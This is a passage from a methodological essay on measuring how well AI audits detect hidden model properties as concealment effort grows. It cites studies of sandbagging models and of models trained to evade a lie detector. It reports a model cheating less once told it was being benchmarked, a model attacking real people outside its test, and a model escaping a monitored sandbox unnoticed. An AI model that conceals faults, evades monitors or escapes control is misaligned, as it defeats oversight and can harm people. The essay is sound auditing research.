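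The standard error of the crossing point, in powers of ten of budget, is roughly the standard error of the gap between the methods divided by the rate at which the gap changes. Here the gap has a standard error of about 15 points and changes by 20 points per tenfold increase in budget, so the crossing has a standard error of three-quarters of a power of ten, a factor of about 6 in either direction. With 80 properties, the factor would fall to about 2.4. When the curves cross at a shallow angle, locating the crossing precisely takes a great many models, but its exact location hardly matters because the methods perform about equally over a wide range around it.

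The curves truly cross only if B is better at one budget and A is better at another. The paired comparison supports A at 1,000 GPU-hours if B's two detections are among A's eight, but it doesn't establish a lead for B at any budget. The best case for B is at 1 GPU-hour, where it may have caught four properties that A missed while missing none that A caught. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven 12.5% of the time.

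The data show much more clearly that B's detection rate falls further than A's as hiding effort increases. For each property, the testers can check whether the comparison shifted towards A or towards B between zero effort and 1,000 GPU-hours. If a property that escapes a method also escapes it at all higher levels of effort, between 9 and 12 properties shifted towards A and at most three towards B. Depending on the exact pairing, p lies between 0.004 and 0.035. A careful report would state that A's detection rate falls less as concealment increases, that A is probably ahead at 1,000 GPU-hours, and that B's lead at low budgets is plausible but unproven.

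If an audit uses a trained tool, its results can also vary by chance from one training run to the next. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained a tool that gets models to describe their own hidden behaviour, and averaged its *AuditBench* results over six separate trainings. If only one copy of such a tool is tested, a crossover might be due to chance in that copy's training rather than to the method.

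### Choosing between two methods

Detection rates are comparable only at similar false-alarm rates. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) compares ways of spotting a concealed training run from a data centre's electricity use, and holds every method to a 1% false-alarm rate. A and B each flagged 2 of 20 controls, so a difference in false-alarm rates doesn't obviously explain why their curves cross, but with only 20 controls the true rates could still differ widely.

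Testers should prefer one method over another if it is at least as good at every level of effort the concealer might use, and better at some. Crossings outside that range don't matter, as with the image classifiers that swapped rank only at changes far larger than their developers had trained them for. A crossing between two methods also doesn't matter if a third method beats both throughout the range. On document-trained *AuditBench* models, an agent that used a helper model to write many openings for the target to complete succeeded 86.6% of the time at the weaker level of concealment and 82.6% at the stronger. It beat both the chat-only agent and the white-box tools at both levels, so an auditor of such models doesn't need to know where those two cross. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, however, no tool beat the chat-only agent by more than 2.1 points.

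When the curves cross inside the relevant range, testers should state where each method does better and not rank the methods overall, for the same reason that no single rating could rank encryption schemes with crossing profiles. For A and B, they could recommend B for budgets up to about 1 GPU-hour and A for budgets of about 100 or more, with no preference in between.

Someone who has to pick one method anyway must consider what budget the concealer might have. A detection curve never rises, so the worst case is always the largest budget possible. If that is 1,000 GPU-hours, A is the cautious choice, with a detection rate of 40% against B's 10%. But if large budgets are unlikely, choosing A means detecting less on average. For example, if the concealer has either 1 GPU-hour or 1,000, B leads by 20 points at the small budget and A leads by 30 at the large one, so B detects more on average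 when the chance of the large budget is below 40%.

Another option is to use both methods. The totals for A and B limit what a combination could achieve, but they don't determine it:

| Budget (GPU-hours) | A detects | B detects | At least one detects | Both detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19–20 | 15–16 |
| 1 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18–20 | 12–14 |
| 10 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11–20 | 1–10 |
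| 100 | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 8–13 | 0–5 |
| 1,000 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8–10 | 0–2 |
| Clean controls wrongly flagged | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2–4 | 0–2 |

Counting a property as detected when either method finds it could help a lot at 10 GPU-hours, where A and B might be finding almost entirely different properties. At 1,000 GPU-hours, it adds at most two detections to A's eight and may raise the false alarms from two to four. If the testers have kept the verdict on each model, they can replace these ranges with exact numbers without more testing.

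The joint false-alarm rate matters especially when one of the methods is prone to false positives. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small add-on trained to make a model report its own learned behaviours. An agent with this add-on identified 59% of *AuditBench* behaviours, against 53% for the next-best tool in the comparison. But the add-on often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. It described something like sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from Cedar and Oak, the two underperforming models from the AI Security Institute's game, and in 15.8% of answers from models that don't sandbag. Adding it to another audit would catch more hidden properties but also raise more false alarms.

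Requiring both methods to agree has the opposite problem, because it can miss genuine findings. Fujiyama and Shamim tried both kinds of combination on their attack-confirming tools. When either a word-matching rule or a panel of AI judges could confirm an attack, the combination accepted 99% of forgeries, compared with 97% for the rule alone and 6% for the panel alone. Requiring both to agree resisted forgery but confirmed none of the genuine findings. They got better results by adding a third verdict, "escalate", which sends unclear cases to a person. One such policy accepted no forgeries and missed no genuine findings, though it sent 97% of the forged evidence to a human analyst. Auditors could likewise investigate further when only one method flags a model.

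Testers should run the two audits separately and then combine the verdicts, because giving one auditor both sets of tools can be worse. One *AuditBench* agent could chat with the model and read transcripts from Petri, a program that tests a model in many prepared scenarios. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 for the chat-only agent. But it recognised concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, against 60 for the chat-only agent, because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own.

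Two audits also take more work than one, so the fair comparison is between the combined audit and the better single method given the same total hours. The combined audit needs its own curve. For any given concealment, the chance that at least one audit succeeds is no lower than the chance for either alone, so the combination's true curve never lies below the higher of the two. How far above it lies depends on how a concealer who knows about both audits divides one budget between them, and nobody built the models in this series that way.

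## Reporting the result and applying it to a real model

The most serious objection to using detection curves outside the laboratory is that nobody knows a real model's concealment budget. Testers know the budget of each model in a series because the concealer kept a log, but nobody keeps such a log for a model that a developer trained to be useful. If that model has a hidden property, an employee may have spent a week hiding it, or ordinary training may have hidden it unintentionally. Testers therefore can't place the model on the horizontal axis, so they can't use the curve to find the chance that an audit of it would succeed.

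Better records would only partly help, because nobody knows how to measure what share of a model's training rewards concealment. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and logs every one. If a millionth of them happened to reward concealment, that would be 10²⁰ operations, about three times the entire training of Cedar, the broad sandbagger in the AI Security Institute's game. If the share was a billionth, it would be less than 1% of Cedar's training. Training that rewards concealment by accident also probably achieves less per operation than training planned by a red team.

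### Using the curve when the budget is unknown

One reply is to use the curve to find a safety margin. Testers estimate the most effort a concealer could plausibly spend, then check that the audit still works at much higher levels. Suppose a developer wants a detection rate of at least 50% and knows from its computing logs that no employee could have used more than 3 GPU-hours unnoticed. Method B from the invented series falls to 50% at about 15 GPU-hours, so the margin is a factor of five.

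That margin is fragile. The lower ends of B's intervals are 70% at 1 GPU-hour and 34% at 10. With GPU-hours on a log scale, a straight line between them reaches 50% at about 3.6 GPU-hours, which cuts the margin to 1.2. A better concealment method could remove the margin, just as better attacks lower the security level of an encryption scheme. The approach also requires someone who can limit how many GPU-hours the concealer uses. A developer can set that limit for its employees, but not for concealment that its training produces by accident.

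A more modest reply is to make the claim conditional. If someone hid a property like the tested ones with at most a given budget, and with methods no better than the tested ones, the audit would find it at least as often as it did at that rung, give or take sampling error. Readers can then supply their own estimate of the budget. Let q be the probability, before the audit, that the model has such a property. Let D be the detection rate at the assumed budget and f the false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

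q(1 − D) / [q(1 − D) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

With q and f both at 10%, a clean result has these effects:

| Assumed concealment budget | Probability after a clean result from A | After a clean result from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 6.9% | 10% |

A clean result from B is very reassuring if nobody tried to hide anything, but it provides no evidence about whether the model has a hidden property if a concealer had 1,000 GPU-hours, because B then flags models with and without one equally often.

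With the conditional claim, someone still has to argue about the budget, but that argument is separate from the audit result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already divides its case in a similar way. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and, separately, that the alignment assessment makes unknown severe misalignment unlikely. A third claim draws on Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. The report lists as a limitation that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. A detection curve would help show how much the rest of the case depends on that possibility.

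People who just want to choose between two audits need to know the budget only if the audits' curves cross within the plausible range, as A's and B's do.

A ranking of auditing methods also has to carry over from the test models to the real one. In *AuditBench*, every test model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers trained the models not to confess because a model that readily confesses is a poor stand-in for a more capable one that might hide its misalignment competently. The usefulness of the auditing tools depended on the training method, and nobody knows which group of test models a future misaligned model would resemble, if any. Testers should therefore publish a curve for each group as well as the average, because a method that leads in every group is a much safer choice than one that leads on average only because of its results on the easiest group.

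The conditional claim is the easiest of these uses to defend, because it can be true even if every guess about the real model's budget is wrong.

### Is evaluation awareness a kind of concealment?

A model might behave better during an audit simply because it recognises that it is being audited. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that when it tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's findings, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

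It is better to treat this awareness as a separate variable, like model size, that can move the whole curve, including its starting point at zero concealment effort. Awareness could lower a detection rate in the same way as deliberate concealment, but it would make a bad unit of effort because testers can't control the amount, another laboratory can't easily reproduce it, and more of it doesn't give a concealer more options.

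Mythos 5.2 correctly suspected that it was in a test, but a model can suspect this without changing what it does, so awareness isn't evidence of hiding either. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas a model hiding its faults should do better there. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating a purpose for the evaluation did, with opposite effects depending on whether that purpose was correct. A mistaken guess about the test's purpose therefore seems to explain these models' worse results better than concealment does.

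*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides at least one counterexample. It tested two Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the share for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment. If the effect is typical, adding such a line would reduce an auditor's chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat at least once in ten independent runs from about 98% to 52%, without any effort by a concealer.

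Developers' published figures don't settle how common such effects are. In Anthropic's automated audits, 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 reached the score at which internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model makes, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because a choice that awareness influenced could be an attempt to hide something or a harmless remark that the scenario looks artificial.

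People measuring a detection curve can estimate the effect by auditing the same models with and without a statement that the conversation is a test. If the detection rates differ, they can plot two curves. They should also record how often the test models and the real model raise the possibility of a test. If the test models rarely do and the real model does in nearly every conversation, the curve may overstate the detection rate for the real model.

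This caution applies to clean results, but an auditor who finds bad behaviour shouldn't dismiss it because the model thought the situation was artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

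### The cost of a curve

A curve takes many more models than a single score. The invented series, with 20 properties and four clean controls at each level, would take about 26,700 GPU-hours, or roughly $80,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Auditing the 120 models with one method would add $72,000 if human auditors spent ten hours on each at $60 an hour.

Testers can often avoid most of the computing bill by starting with the low budgets. The models and controls for 1 and 10 GPU-hours cost about $800 together. If detection has fallen to the false-alarm rate by 10 GPU-hours, testers don't need to build the more expensive models, because the true curve can't rise again. They should spend part of the savings on more models at 10 GPU-hours, to check that the low rate isn't due to chance.

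Sharing models would also spread the cost of producing a curve. *AuditBench* trained small adapters instead of whole models, and released versions for a 70-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one, so other laboratories can audit them without paying for training. A public series of models would offer the same saving, but its organisers would have to keep some models private so that developers couldn't tune their audits to the published answers.

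These sums are small for a large developer compared with the cost of training a model. They may be too expensive for a university group, and a score at one stated budget is more useful than a curve with only three models at each level of effort.

### False precision

A label such as "1,000 GPU-hours" is less exact than it looks, because another concealer might hide the property equally well with 300 GPU-hours, or fail to with 3,000.

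This matters less for comparing two audits than for judging one. If a laboratory's concealers are three times less efficient than average, every budget in the series is three times too large, and both curves sit too far right by the same distance on a logarithmic axis. The half-detection budgets of about 32 GPU-hours for A and 12 for B would both be wrong, but their ratio would be unchanged. Anyone who wants to know whether an audit can detect what a particular employee hid using 12 GPU-hours needs the absolute figure, and should treat it as correct to within a factor of ten at best.

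Reports should therefore round budgets heavily. A report can reasonably say that either method loses half its initial advantage over false alarms somewhere between 10 and 100 GPU-hours, but it should not give the figure as 31.6 GPU-hours.

### Curves go out of date

A curve measured today will overstate an audit's strength once concealers find better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that improvements halve the effort needed for a given concealment each year. After three years, a concealer could do with 12.5 GPU-hours what used to take 100. Method B's detection rate at 12.5 GPU-hours would then drop from about 52% to 25% with the same audit.

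The models under audit also change. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation might become harder. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

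In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, 凤凰网科技 reports, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% leaves out, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The experiment tested monitoring, not auditing, but an audit's results on older models could become misleading just as quickly.

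Testers can keep a curve usable for longer by storing every model in the series and keeping the same version of the auditor available. When someone publishes a new concealment method, the testers can try it at one or two budgets and lower the curve where the method reduces detection. If the auditor has changed, they need to run the whole series again. A report should name the events that would make its curve obsolete, such as a new concealment method or the release of a much more capable model.

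### Publishing a curve without publishing a recipe

Publishing the best concealment methods in detail would help other laboratories reproduce a curve, but it would also help anyone trying to hide something from an audit. To interpret a curve, most readers need only the budget, the number of methods, their general type (such as training against confession) and the measured effect of each. Testers can show the full procedure to a few outside reviewers, who can check the log and repeat one rung. Testers can also let other auditors examine the finished models without explaining how the concealer made them.

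Published research has been more open than this. *AuditBench* released its training data and the software that produces its models. That seems reasonable for ordinary training against confession, which many researchers already know how to do. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Hiskias Dingeto describes a model trained to evade the study's own detector, so that developers can anticipate the attack, and argues that the model gains no capability beyond defeating this one detector. That argument holds while the detector is a research tool. If a regulator came to rely on the detector, the ability to defeat it would matter, and publication would need more thought.

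Withholding details of how an audit was tested also makes the curve harder to trust, because developers could report an impressive curve after a feeble attempt at concealment. A curve with secret methods is therefore credible only if outside reviewers have examined those methods.

### When one score is enough

A developer who cares about a single maximum budget can often test at that budget alone. If it needs 70% detection against anyone with up to 100 GPU-hours, and the audit reaches 70% against a concealer with 100, the audit should do at least as well against concealers with less, because the true detection rate never rises as the budget grows. The concealer in the test must also be allowed to use methods that take little compute, such as the short instruction that worked better than training in the experiments by Ashok and colleagues.

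One score is also enough if an audit can't tell models with a hidden property from clean ones at zero concealment budget, because there is no detection ability for concealment to reduce. A researcher who wants to know whether a new tool helps with one fixed set of models can report the scores on that set, provided the conclusion is limited to that level of concealment.

Dingeto's study reports a result at zero rounds of feedback and is a good example of a properly limited claim. The method comes from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto shows a model a question with several possible answers and uses the model's internal activity to identify the one it recognises as correct.

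The method picked out the right answer 85% of the time (95% interval 83–87%) on questions that a model trained to sandbag got wrong on purpose, and about 30% of the time on questions the model really couldn't answer. On two sandbagging or restricted models built by other researchers, it did so 93% (90–97%) and 90% (85–93%) of the time.

Dingeto limits the study's claim to models that weren't trained to evade the method, because training a model to evade it lowered the readings to the level of questions the model couldn't answer, even though the model still had the knowledge. Dingeto also retracts an earlier report that one version of the detector survived this attack, because that version was tested on the same data used to fit it.

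Before using the method, an auditor would need to know its false-alarm rate and how much its results vary between training runs. Dingeto scores each wrong answer to judge whether the model is concealing knowledge or doesn't know the answer. For one sandbagging model, a randomly chosen concealed answer scored higher than a randomly chosen unknown one about 72% of the time. That figure doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold the auditor sets. Several of the test models also come from a single training run each, so another run might give different results. These gaps don't make the study's claim misleading, because the text states the condition on which the high detection figures depend.

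### A reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Property | What the testers hid, how many different properties there were, how they implanted them, and what counted as finding one |
| Auditor's resources | The people or the exact AI model, with their access, tools, time or token limit, and runs per model |
| Effort unit | The unit, as a maximum, with the limits on all other resources |
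| Range tested | Every rung, including zero, and the number and type of concealment methods tried |
| Detection | Counts and 95% intervals at each rung |
| False alarms | Count, 95% interval, and how the testers trained the clean controls |
| Persistence check | The test for the property after concealment, the minimum rate, and how many models failed |
| Evaluation awareness | How often the test models and the real model considered that they might be in a test |
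| Date | When the testers measured the curve, and what would make it obsolete |
| Limit of the claim | The last rung, and what the testers know about the real model's budget |

Here is a completed statement for method A, with invented details where the series didn't supply them:

> In November 2026, the testers trained 20 different behaviours into copies of one 70-billion-parameter model, using example conversations, and hid each behaviour at five maximum budgets from 0 to 1,000 GPU-hours, failed attempts included. At each budget above zero, the concealer could also use 40 person-hours, tried three kinds of training against disclosure, and received no feedback from the audit. After concealment, every model still showed its behaviour in at least 20% of 50 test scenarios; two failed this check at first, and the testers replaced them and counted the extra work. The auditor was an AI agent that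 could only chat with the model and write up to 25,000 tokens. It audited each model once, without knowing the budget, and had to name the behaviour. It succeeded on 16 of 20 models at 0 GPU-hours (95% interval 58–92%), 14 at 1 (48–85%), 10 at 10 (30–70%), and 8 at both 100 and 1,000 (22–61%). It also wrongly reported a behaviour in 2 of 20 clean controls that had received the same concealment training (3–30%), so its advantage over false alarms at 1,000 GPU-hours is uncertain. The same audit found no hidden behaviour in the developer's new model, whose concealment budget is unknown. If someone had hidden a comparable behaviour in it with up to 1,000 GPU-hours and methods no better than those tested, the audit could have missed it about 60% of the time (39–78%). The true risk of a miss may be higher, because the new model said it might be in a test in 60% of its conversations, compared with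 12% for the test models. A new concealment method or a new version of the auditor would make these figures obsolete, and the testers make no claim about budgets above 1,000 GPU-hours.
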